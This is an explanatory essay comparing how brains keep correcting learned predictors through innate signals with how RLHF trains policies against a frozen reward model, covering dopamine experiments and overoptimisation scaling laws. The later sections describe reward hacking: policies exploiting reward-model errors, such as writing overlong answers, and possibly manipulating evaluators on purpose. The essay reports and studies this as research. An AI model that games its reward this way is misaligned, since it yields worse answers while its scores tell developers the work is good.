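# Continual correction of learned evaluators in brains, and frozen reward models in AI

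## What is a learned evaluator, and what does it mean to correct one?

A learned evaluator is a trained predictor that scores situations, actions or outputs as good or bad. Animal brains contain such predictors, and engineers build them to train chatbots. For example, the smell of a bakery doesn't attract a child the first time she walks past, but after a few visits where she eats a bun and tastes the sugar, the smell alone makes her want to go in. AI developers train a reward model, a network that stands in for human preferences, in a similar way. They show people two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and train the network on thousands of such choices until it can score answers that nobody has rated.

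Each evaluator predicts something outside itself. The child's evaluator predicts sweetness, and the reward model predicts a person's choice. The *ground-truth signal* is the signal that training treats as correct. Despite its name, it can be wrong, since an artificial sweetener also tastes sweet and a tired annotator sometimes picks the worse answer. An *innate signal* is a ground-truth signal produced by circuits that the genome specifies, as with sweetness or pain.

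Correcting an evaluator means comparing its prediction with the ground-truth signal that follows, and using the difference, called the *prediction error*, to adjust it. Suppose the bakery changes hands and sells only salted rolls. The child still expects sugar when she smells the bakery, but none comes, so her prediction falls a little with each visit. This correction happens only because she keeps tasting what she buys. If she only walked past, her prediction could stay wrong for years.

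Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The *policy* is the model or animal whose behaviour an evaluator shapes, here the chatbot or the child. A *critic* is an evaluator that predicts how much reward is still to come and keeps updating while the policy learns. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that raw rewards are a noisy teaching signal and that the critic's estimate reduces the noise. The policy can then learn from whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The child's response to the bakery smell is roughly a critic.

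### How a reward model enters training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first drew attention for using people's preferences to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without access to a reward function, and ChatGPT later made it famous. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the basic recipe in three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences to train a reward model, and optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Laboratories now combine RLHF with other methods, in particular reinforcement learning with a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes by checking an answer or running a test. RLHF is still the main method for training style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

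Preference collection begins when the instruction-following model writes two answers, A and B, to one prompt, and a person picks the better one. Chaudhari and colleagues note that comparing answers takes less effort than scoring them out of ten and is less prone to inconsistency, and that ranking several answers yields many training pairs (four answers give six).

The reward model has to turn these choices into scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

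P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made more probable, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each preferred answer. If the network gave 88% to the answer the person chose, the loss is 0.13. If it gave 12%, the loss is 2.1, and the gradient on the scores is about seven times as large. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself, and adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities.

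Then the reward model stops changing. The policy starts out as a copy of the instruction-following model, writes answers and receives scores, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards the answers that score well. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the quantity that PPO maximises as a reward minus a penalty:

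total reward = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability the policy now gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it. β sets the weight of the penalty. If the policy is now ten times as likely as the starting model to write some answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points.

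The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have written. Developers use the penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model. It measures only how far the policy has moved, so a policy with a small penalty can still be worse than the starting model, and one with a large penalty can be better.

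PPO also trains a critic. Because people rated whole answers, the reward model gives one score at the end, perhaps after several hundred words. The critic estimates that score while the answer is being written, and its estimates improve as more answers are finished. RLHF therefore contains an evaluator that is constantly corrected, but the corrections come from the reward model's scores, and people make no judgements at this stage.

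A *frozen reward model* is one whose parameters no longer change while a policy trains against it. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, each round of preference labels covers 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trains for 6,000 steps against the reward model that those labels produced. (A larger network, the *gold reward model*, stands in for the human judges there, which makes it possible to measure how far the smaller one goes wrong.)

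No set of labels could cover everything a policy might write. The LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Chaudhari et al.), so it has about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token answers. Many scoring functions fit the labelled examples perfectly, and almost all of them are wrong on some other answers. The labelled answers also came from the starting model, whereas optimisation is meant to produce a policy that writes differently.

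More labels of the same kind may not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the process may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited preference data and unlimited training, because a reward model that cannot match human preferences exactly must be wrong about some answers. Fitting it to the early policy's answers pushes the errors onto answers that policy seldom produces, but the later policy may produce them often.

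*Proxy drift* is the widening gap between an evaluator's scores and the ground truth as training pushes behaviour towards high scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats it as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. It recommends testing the finished system on fresh human judgements rather than relying only on the reward model's score.

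### The brain's learning and steering subsystems

The clearest counterpart to this scheme in the brain is a proposal by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. It is one researcher's synthesis of a large neuroscience literature. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (2026) sorts brain regions by whether they have to learn before they are useful to the animal. Byrnes thinks the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus and part of the amygdala do. He calls these regions, which make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, the Learning Subsystem. The hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth, and with a few smaller structures they form the Steering Subsystem.

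On his account, the genome supplies the Learning Subsystem's learning rules and large-scale wiring, and experience supplies its content, so he is not claiming that it starts as a blank slate.

The Steering Subsystem trains the Learning Subsystem by sending it signals. A genome can specify a circuit that responds to sugar, but not one that responds to bakeries, let alone to the particular neurons that will come to represent bakeries in one child's cortex. Byrnes proposes that the brain overcomes this limit with a large set of learned predictors, each trained to anticipate one innate response.

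Adam Marblestone, who once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team, gives an example in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). When something small and dark moves quickly towards a person's body, an innate circuit produces a flinch. Other neurons, for example in the amygdala, learn to predict that flinch just before it happens. They can use anything the person has learned about the world, including the concept of a spider. After enough training, the sentence "there's a spider on your back" activates these neurons even when no spider is visible. The innate circuit provides the training signal, and the prediction generalises because its inputs include learned concepts.

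Marblestone endorses the scheme in Asterisk, calling it a remarkable synthesis, but he also writes that it is "far from validated in its details". In the interview with Patel, he describes it as "very speculative". One piece of evidence he offers is a 2023 survey of the mouse brain, which found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put its species-specific instructions there, but the finding is also compatible with other explanations of why those regions are so varied.

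Newborns should be a sharper test, since on Byrnes's view the cortex should contribute nothing useful until it has learned. He cites the developmental researchers Blumberg and Adolph, who hold that the cortex does not control eye, face, head and limb movements at birth. He also warns that such evidence is hard to interpret. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue.

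The genome largely fixes the innate circuits, but experience can still adjust some of them. Byrnes lists examples in the Steering Subsystem. One circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive after it repeatedly wins fights, and one in the rat increases the appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. He regards these as adjustable settings, perhaps a single number each, whereas a learning system might tune thousands or millions of parameters.

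The comparison with RLHF doesn't depend on most of this theory, and it would still hold if large patches of cortex turned out to work from birth. It does require that some signals, such as sweetness and pain, depend on what happens to the body and not only on what a learned predictor expected, and that these signals keep arriving throughout life.

### A fixed measurement and a fixed guess

The brain and RLHF each have a part that keeps learning and a part that is largely fixed, but the fixed parts respond to different things. In the brain, the innate circuits stay much the same while the predictors they train keep changing. In RLHF, the critic keeps changing, but its target comes from a reward model that is a learned guess and no longer changes.

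The taste circuit responds to sugar in the mouth, whatever the child expected. The reward model takes in text and estimates how a person would have judged it, without receiving the person's actual judgement as an input. A thermometer and a network that has learned to estimate temperatures from photographs of rooms differ in the same way. Both are fixed, and both will give a number for a room they have never been used in. If the heating fails in a room that looks cosy, the thermometer reading drops, but the network's estimate does not, because the room still looks the same.

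This is why the critic's constant updating gives so little protection against the reward model's mistakes. A critic that predicted every score perfectly would have no prediction error left, but it would reproduce all of those mistakes, and nothing in the loop could reveal them.

None of this gives the brain access to what evolution selected for. The tongue, for example, detects sugar rather than nourishment. Marblestone argues in his Asterisk essay that survival and reproduction come far too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution supplied intermediate rewards such as food, warmth and play. These rewards are also proxies, and their advantage over a frozen reward model is only that they keep responding to facts about the body and its surroundings that the learned predictor may have got wrong.

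| Role | In an animal | In standard RLHF | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The animal, choosing what to do | The language model, choosing what to write | The animal goes on learning for life |
| Ground-truth signal | Sweetness, pain, warmth | Human preference labels | Innate signals keep arriving; labels come before optimisation and record a judgement |
| Fixed part during learning | Innate circuits, largely set by the genome | Frozen reward model | The circuits respond to bodily events; the reward model predicts an opinion |
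| Critic | Learned predictors of reward | PPO's value function | Fairly close, though Byrnes proposes hundreds or thousands of predictors for different signals |
| Limit on change | No obvious counterpart | KL penalty towards the starting model | The penalty has no direct equivalent in Byrnes's scheme |

The table's first row does not show a second kind of freezing. After training ends, developers normally fix the language model's own parameters and release it. A deployed model can use a name mentioned earlier in the conversation because the name is still in its input, but the conversation does not change its parameters. Marblestone writes that no current AI is capable of fully continuous learning. The reward model is frozen earlier, while the policy is still changing quickly and can learn to exploit errors in the reward model's scores.

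Developers usually freeze the reward model, but not always. In *iterated RLHF*, they collect new preferences on what the current policy writes (*relabeling*), retrain the reward model on them and optimise the policy again, so each reward model stays frozen for only one round. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) goes further, with an algorithm that alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy. Both methods give the reward model new evidence that can correct it, much as the next bite of bun does for the child.

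The claim to be tested is that ongoing correction limits proxy drift, and the early evidence is mixed. Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds reduced the problem, but a small amount of it remained after four rounds under every design they tried. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports experiments that used a frozen critic as the reward, on tasks whose answers can be checked. Over 310 training steps, the critic's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones showed no significant decline in any healthy run. Even with a steady ranking, the runs that used the raw score as their reward got worse late in training, as the policy exploited a leftover bias about length. The ranking did slip in one run, where the policy had almost stopped finishing its answers and the critic had never been fitted to text of that kind. A frozen evaluator may therefore last quite well as long as the policy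 stays near what the evaluator was trained on. If so, the need for correction depends less on elapsed time than on how far the policy's behaviour has moved.

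## How do innate signals keep retraining the brain's predictors?

Each time the child bites into a bun, her brain can compare the sweetness she expected with the sweetness she tastes. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how far such a comparison should move the expectation:

change in V = α(λ − V)

V is the prediction and λ is the outcome that follows, so λ − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α sets what share of the error each experience removes.

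Suppose a sweet bun counts as λ = 1, a salted roll counts as λ = 0, and α is 0.2. On her first visit the child expects nothing, so the error is 1 and V rises to 0.2. On the next bun the error is only 0.8, so V rises by 0.16 to 0.36. After five buns, V is 0.67. If the bakery then switches to salted rolls, the error becomes negative, and V falls to 0.54 after one roll and 0.22 after five. If the bakery instead sold sweet buns on a random half of its days, V would eventually hover around 0.5, where a bun raises it by 0.1 and a roll lowers it by 0.1. The child would keep making errors, but they would cancel out on average.

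Much of the rule's influence comes from its explanation of blocking, which Leon Kamin first demonstrated in rats. Once a rat has fully learned that a tone predicts an outcome, adding a light to the tone teaches it very little about the light, even though the light and the outcome now always occur together. Closeness in time is therefore not enough for learning. Rescorla and Wagner accounted for this by subtracting from λ the summed predictions of all the cues present. If the tone already has a V of 0.95, the tone and light share an error of 0.05, and the light gains only 0.01 on its first trial, compared with 0.2 if both cues were new.

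Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, point out that the rule does not represent time within a trial. It also fails to predict that animals learn more slowly about a cue they have often met without any consequence. *Extinction* is the decline of a learned response when its cue keeps appearing without the predicted outcome. The rule treats this decline as plain unlearning, but Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, reject that account because extinguished responses can return.

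### Learning before the outcome arrives

In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced temporal-difference learning, which applies the same idea from moment to moment. The value of a moment is now an estimate of all the reward still to come, and the error compares neighbouring moments:

prediction error = r + γV(next moment) − V(this moment)

Here r is any reward that arrives between the two moments, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. As before, the learner multiplies the error by α and adds the result to V(this moment).

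This example divides a visit to the bakery into two moments, smelling the bread in the street and standing at the counter just before the first bite. α stays at 0.2 and, for simplicity, γ is 1. The table shows the value of each moment over five visits with sweet buns, then over five visits with salted rolls for a child who had already learned both values fully, so that each starts at 1.

| Visit | Smell (sweet buns) | Counter (sweet buns) | Smell (salted rolls) | Counter (salted rolls) |
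|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.33 |

In this scheme, sugar corrects the counter's value directly, but only the counter's value corrects the smell's. This lets an animal learn about early warnings and distant opportunities, but it slows correction. After five disappointing visits, the counter has lost two-thirds of its value and the smell has lost only about a quarter.

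Once an animal has learned that a smell precedes sugar, the scheme predicts no error when the sugar arrives on schedule. The smell should produce a positive error, because the animal didn't expect it. If the sugar doesn't arrive, a negative error should occur at the moment it was due. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, programs that learned by this method played backgammon and chess at master level. The method remains a standard way to train critics.

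### Byrnes's circuit: defer or override

Byrnes has proposed a hypothetical circuit that could do something similar in the brain. His main example is the production of digestive enzymes, which should begin shortly before food reaches the stomach. A learned predictor, which he places in the striatum and neighbouring regions, receives signals about what the animal perceives, does and plans, and predicts how much enzyme the body should be making a fraction of a second later. This prediction goes to innate circuitry in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains a switch with two settings.

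In "defer-to-predictor" mode, the innate circuitry passes the predictor's guess on as the command to produce enzymes, and a copy returns to the predictor as its training target. In the notation of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, λ equals V, so the error is zero and no connections between neurons change. Byrnes imagines a worm-like animal digging steadily in the seabed. While its surroundings and activity stay the same, it can remain in this mode for many minutes and learn nothing, even if the guess is poor.

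In "override" mode, the innate circuitry ignores the guess and imposes its own value. It increases enzyme production when food is already in the mouth and the animal has too few enzymes to digest it, and it stops production when the predictor has been signaling for enzymes for a long time and no food has come. Either way, the training target differs from the guess, and the predictor learns from the difference. After enough experience, upward and downward overrides should be about equally frequent, because any imbalance would keep pushing the guess in one direction until the imbalance disappeared. The child at the unpredictable bakery reached the same kind of balance at 0.5.

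The predictor can also learn without an override if the situation changes. If the digging animal suddenly smells food, the predictor's guess rises, and the new guess becomes the target for the one it made a moment earlier. This is essentially the temporal-difference step from the street to the counter. It improves the earlier guess only if the later one is based on better information, which is usually true but not guaranteed.

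Each predictor in Byrnes's scheme would have its own circuit of this kind. One of them acts as a critic by predicting what he calls valence, the brain's overall estimate of whether the current thought or plan is good or bad. He describes feeling cold, thinking of a cosy sweater upstairs and going to fetch it. For the thirty seconds on the stairs, nothing good has happened yet, and the innate circuitry leaves the predictor's optimistic estimate in place. The warmth of the sweater then triggers an override. Because he had the idea of fetching the sweater in mind the whole time, he argues, a single correction can attach to that idea and need not pass back through each earlier step. If he is right, the lag in the bakery table would be much shorter for an animal that keeps a goal in mind.

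Textbook temporal-difference learning adds up all future rewards. Byrnes deliberately departs from this by having his switch train the predictor to expect the next override, whenever it comes. He finds this closer to experience, because a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. He allows that the truth may lie between the two, and he doesn't think the difference matters much.

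An override can happen without an external event. Byrnes retells a story from the psychotherapist David Burns, who as a schoolboy climbed a twelve-foot ladder to cure his fear of heights and stood at the top in terror for about fifteen minutes, until the fear suddenly vanished. Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit eventually cancelled a taxing alarm that nothing had justified, and that the cancellation trained the fear predictors, though he admits this is very speculative. By the same logic, a prediction that never triggers an override can stay wrong indefinitely.

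### Faking a reward prediction error

Nobody has tested this whole circuit, but many experiments bear on the narrower claim that a signal at the time of an outcome retrains the earlier prediction. The best-known candidate for that signal is dopamine, a chemical messenger that midbrain neurons release in the striatum and elsewhere.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from the dopamine neurons of macaques with the errors that temporal-difference learning predicts. Dudhabhate and Costa report that between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons fitted the predicted pattern. These neurons fired more when a reward, or a cue for reward, came unexpectedly, didn't change their firing when a reward was fully expected, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. The responses are fast, and *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*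 puts the increase in firing at one or two hundred milliseconds.

*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* notes that recordings like these cannot establish that dopamine causes learning. The neurons might only reflect an error that another part of the brain uses. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) therefore created the signal artificially, under conditions in which rats normally learn little (*A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*).

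The researchers first confirmed blocking in 23 rats. For about two weeks, a thirty-second sound signaled that sugar water was available at a port in the wall. Then, for four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound. When the light later came on by itself, rats trained this way spent less time at the port than rats that had first heard the sound during those four days.

In the main experiment every rat followed the blocking schedule, so the sugar water was always fully expected. The experiment used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light, with an optical fibre implanted above the dopamine neurons. During the four days with both cues, nine rats received a one-second train of light pulses with each delivery of sugar water, and another nine received the pulses between trials. Ten more received the pulses with the sugar water but lacked the genetic modification that makes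 the neurons respond to light.

When the flashing light first appeared alone, the rats with well-timed stimulation responded to it more than either of the other groups did. The burst of dopamine had apparently caused them to learn about a redundant cue. The effect was short-lived, and over all three test trials the difference between the groups was only a trend (p = 0.055). The rats received no sugar during the test, so extinction may have begun at once, but a result that rests on one trial per rat should be treated with some caution.

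Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation had simply made the sugar water more enjoyable. They paired stimulation with one of two flavoured sugar solutions that rats liked equally, and the rats still liked them equally afterwards.

The researchers then tested negative errors. Rats that had learned to expect sugar water after a sound now received plain water, and some received dopamine stimulation as they drank it. Rats without well-timed stimulation soon lost interest in the sound. Those with it kept going to the port, and the next day, with the laser off, they still got there faster than the others, though they spent no more time there. When the researchers withheld the liquid altogether, stimulation again kept the response going, and a day later the rats still reached the port faster and spent more time there.

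The stimulated rats' tongues were working normally and the sugar was gone, yet their behaviour adjusted much less. The researchers suggest that it still declined somewhat because the stimulation may not have fully cancelled the natural dip in firing, or because other circuits were suppressing a response that had become useless.

### A missing puff of air

Animals also learn to predict unpleasant outcomes, such as a puff of air to the eye. If a tone repeatedly comes just before the puff, an animal learns to close its eyelid in time. This learning depends on the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and on the inferior olive, a brainstem structure whose axons are called climbing fibres. The puff excites the climbing fibres, and learning follows. As the animal gets better at blinking, the cerebellum increasingly inhibits these fibres, and in a trained animal this inhibition roughly balances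 the excitation from the puff.

If the tone comes without the puff, only the inhibition remains, and the climbing fibres briefly fire below their resting rate of about one impulse per second. In 2002 Javier Medina and two colleagues in Houston tested whether this dip teaches an animal to stop blinking. They trained rabbits with a tone and stimulation near the eye, and infused drugs into the inferior olive. The infusion reached the right spot in only four of the twenty rabbits, and all the results come from those four.

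While receiving picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibition, the rabbits kept blinking through 108 presentations of the tone alone, enough to extinguish the response under normal conditions. While receiving NBQX, which blocks excitation, they stopped blinking to the tone even though stimulation near the eye still followed it. This decline was statistically indistinguishable from ordinary extinction.

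To test whether NBQX had spread to a region that produces the blink and shut it down, the researchers started the infusion forty minutes before the session. In the earlier test, the blinks had vanished by forty minutes into the infusion. This time the rabbits still blinked at first, then gradually stopped over repeated trials, so the loss depended on experience with the tone and not just on the time since the infusion began.

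Four rabbits is a small sample, and drugs act slowly and on many cells. In *A cerebello-olivary signal for negative prediction error is sufficient to cause extinction* (2020), Kim, Ohmae and Medina say that earlier manipulations, including drug infusions, sometimes destabilised the whole circuit, making the results hard to interpret. They repeated the test in mice with optogenetics, using light to activate the cerebellum's inhibitory connection to the inferior olive for a fifth of a second around each puff.

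Although the puffs continued on every trial, the six stimulated mice gradually stopped blinking to the tone, at about the same rate as mice undergoing normal extinction. Five control mice, which received the light but lacked the protein that responds to it, kept blinking. After the laser sessions ended, the stimulated mice averaged fewer than two learned blinks in their first ten trials, then relearned the response. In seven mice, delivering the pulse about a third of a second after the puff had no effect, so the timing of the inhibition matters.

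The mice learned to leave the eye open when the tone sounded, even though the air still hit the eye and triggered as large a reflex blink as before. Kim and colleagues point out that many other neurons must have been signaling an error, but the signal from the inferior olive overrode them. An innate signal can therefore keep arriving in the body yet fail to correct a predictor if the one pathway that carries it to that predictor is blocked. They also mention a limitation that the inferior olive shares with dopamine neurons. A cell that normally fires about once a second can fire much faster but only slightly slower, so it can represent a large pleasant surprise far better than a large disappointment.

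### When the expected shock doesn't come

The absence of an expected punishment can also produce a positive prediction error. If an animal expects a shock worth −1 and nothing happens, the error is 0 − (−1), or +1. A system that predicts overall value should therefore respond to a missing shock as it does to unexpected sugar.

Salinas-Hernández, Vogel and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons drive fear extinction learning*, found that dopamine neurons in mice became active when an expected aversive event failed to occur, but only early in extinction, while its absence was still surprising. The size of the signal correlated strongly with how well the mice learned that the cue was now safe.

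*A dopaminergic switch for fear to safety transitions* tested whether rats need this dopamine signal to learn that a tone they fear has become safe. The rats first learned to fear the tone because a foot shock followed it. The next day they heard the tone without the shock, and light silenced their dopamine neurons at the moment when the shock would have come. A day later they heard the tone again, as a test of how much safety they had learned. *Dopamine*, a review that connects this work with psychotherapy, reports that silencing these neurons when the shock was omitted prevented fear extinction in one study and disrupted it in another, while activating them sped it up.

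Climbing fibres fall silent when an expected air puff doesn't come, because the cerebellum is predicting the puff itself. Dopamine neurons fire when an expected shock doesn't come, because its absence is better than the animal expected. These two teaching signals therefore change in opposite directions when an unpleasant event is omitted. This fits Byrnes's picture of many predictors with separate targets, though it would also fit other theories with more than one learning system.

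### Changing a value without a new taste

All the learning described so far needs an outcome or the absence of an expected one, but some evaluations can change without either. Robinson and Berridge reported in 2013 that rats that had always disliked a cue for very salty water approached it at once when the researchers deprived them of salt. The rats had not tasted the salt in their new state, so they could not yet have learned that it would now be pleasant.

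The Rescorla–Wagner rule with a single V cannot produce this. Suppose the cue's V starts at −1, the salt is now worth +1, and α is 0.2. The first taste would raise V to −0.6, the second to −0.28 and the third to −0.02. The cue would become attractive only after a fourth taste.

Byrnes explains the result with two predictors. One has learned that the cue means a salty taste is coming, which is still true. The valence predictor still predicts a bad outcome, because the cue has always been followed by something unpleasant. The innate circuitry receives both predictions, along with signals about the body's salt level. It has an inborn rule that salt is good when the body lacks it, so it overrides the valence prediction before any salt reaches the tongue.

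Another possible explanation is that the rat pictures the outcome and judges it against its present needs. Byrnes's proposal may be one version of this idea. Any explanation requires the rat to have learned what the cue predicts, as well as whether it is good or bad. Dopamine recordings also support this requirement. Dudhabhate and Costa cite evidence that making a particular food less desirable immediately reduces the dopamine response to it.

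The rat could revalue the cue only because it had already learned that the cue meant salt, and because its innate circuitry had a use for that information. If the experimenters had secretly replaced the salt with something else, the rat would have had to taste the new liquid to find out. A standard reward model lacks even this limited ability, because it compresses everything it has learned about an answer into one score. If people's preferences change, it has no separate prediction of, say, the answer's length for a developer to reweight.

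### The dispute over what dopamine encodes

The original form of temporal-difference learning assumes a single value function, which changes only when the animal directly experiences a change in value. The salt experiment is hard to reconcile with that assumption, as are several other results from studies of the dopamine system.

Dudhabhate and Costa write that reward prediction errors are clearest in dopamine neurons that project from the midbrain to the ventral striatum, and that many other dopamine neurons behave quite differently. Even in the ventral striatum, researchers found in 2013 that dopamine release climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the classic theory predicts no error in that case. Defenders of the theory could explain these ramps with a fairly small added assumption, that value rises more and more steeply as the goal gets closer.

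Other findings are harder to explain. Some dopamine neurons respond when the kind of reward changes but its value hardly does. This weakens one argument from the blocking experiment. Steinberg and colleagues had doubted that their rats could tell stimulation from sugar, partly because dopamine neurons did not seem to distinguish rewards by their sensory qualities.

*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* challenges the interpretation of stimulation experiments more directly. Its three experiments activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning which events follow which, both with and without reward. If dopamine carried a value error, a cue that came before the stimulation should have become valuable in its own right, but it didn't. Instead, the rats learned to associate the cue with whatever event came next, even when that event was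 worthless to them. A rat that goes to the port when a light flashes may therefore have learned either that the light is good or that it means sugar water, and the time it spends at the port doesn't show which.

In 2022, Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine release conveys causal associations. On this view, the signal helps an animal work out what causes a reward rather than measuring how far the reward exceeded a forecast. Dudhabhate and Costa list this among several alternatives to temporal-difference learning, along with the idea that dopamine marks events as salient, whether good or bad.

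Replies to these challenges generally keep the prediction error but change what it measures. In one group of models, the brain has several value functions in parallel, each with its own dopamine neurons, so a change in appetite can alter the weight of one without retraining the rest. In another, errors can concern any feature of an event, including its identity, as well as its value. Dudhabhate and Costa find this broader kind of error attractive, and Costa has co-authored experiments that support it, so their review is not neutral. They expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference account substantially or to abandon it.

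The results of the experiments with light and drugs hold either way, since each experiment changed what an animal learned by changing a signal when an outcome occurred or was omitted. It is still unclear how much information such a signal contains. If the broader view is right, a child who expects a sweet roll and bites into a salty one learns from the error both that the roll was disappointing and that it was salty instead of sweet. PPO's critic learns from a single number, which cannot encode both facts separately.

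## What goes wrong when a reward model is frozen?

When a reward model is frozen, the policy learns to produce the outputs it overrates, but nothing then lowers those ratings. By contrast, a child who expects too much from a bakery goes in to taste the buns because of that expectation, and soon corrects it.

Suppose developers fit a reward model to an early policy's answers about cooking, which run from 50 to 300 words. People usually prefer the longer answers in that range because they are more complete, so the reward model learns to add points for length. The policy then tries slightly longer answers, they score well, and training makes them more likely. Eventually it writes 2,000 words on how to boil an egg. The reward model has no labels for answers that long, so it extends the pattern it learned and keeps adding points for length. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length as their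 example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would prefer a short one.

The reward model also scores some answers too low. It may underrate an excellent one-line answer, for example, but the policy then seldom writes one-line answers, and the only harm is a missed opportunity. Because training selects for high scores, it favors answers that the reward model overrates over those it underrates. So even if the errors average to zero over all possible answers, the scores of the answers that training favors will be too high on average.

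Random error alone would make high scores overstate quality, but it would not make optimisation harmful. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores four points above average is then only two points better than average, on average, and one that scores six points above is three points better. Higher scores therefore still indicate better answers on average. Quality can fall as the score rises only if the relationship between them changes, as it does with the egg. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this change as typical in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They report that high scores go with real quality early in training, but that superficial features dominate the scores later.

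### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Measuring this decline with human judges would have taken a very large number of labels, so Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised against each small model and used the gold model to track the true reward.

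They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, without any change to the policy's parameters. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in gold score, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

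reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gain erodes. Take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1. The formula gives zero at d = 0 and again at d = 10, and it peaks halfway between them.

| d | KL divergence | Gain without erosion (β = 0) | True gain (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 |
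| 7.5 | 56.25 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

The third column resembles what a developer without a gold model would see, since the small models' own scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. At d = 10 the score is higher than at any earlier point, but the policy is no better than when it started, and beyond d = 10 the policy is worse than when it started.

These values make the arithmetic easy, but they aren't realistic for best-of-n. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt, whereas the largest experiment used 60,000, a d of about 3.2. The researchers had chosen the formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, so that experiment was a real test of it.

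The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gently after its peak, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice for best-of-n. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, it peaks at d = 2.7 and reaches zero at d = 7.4. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more labels also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved results substantially, but training on the same labels four times did not. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

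These results measure the gap between a small reward model and a large one. If human labels misrepresent what people want, that adds a further gap, which the experiment could not detect. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator.

The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy straight from preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also described how often GPT-4 preferred such a policy's answers. A formula quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. But the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the answers still rose and then fell, which suggests that a fixed set of preferences can be enough to cause this pattern.

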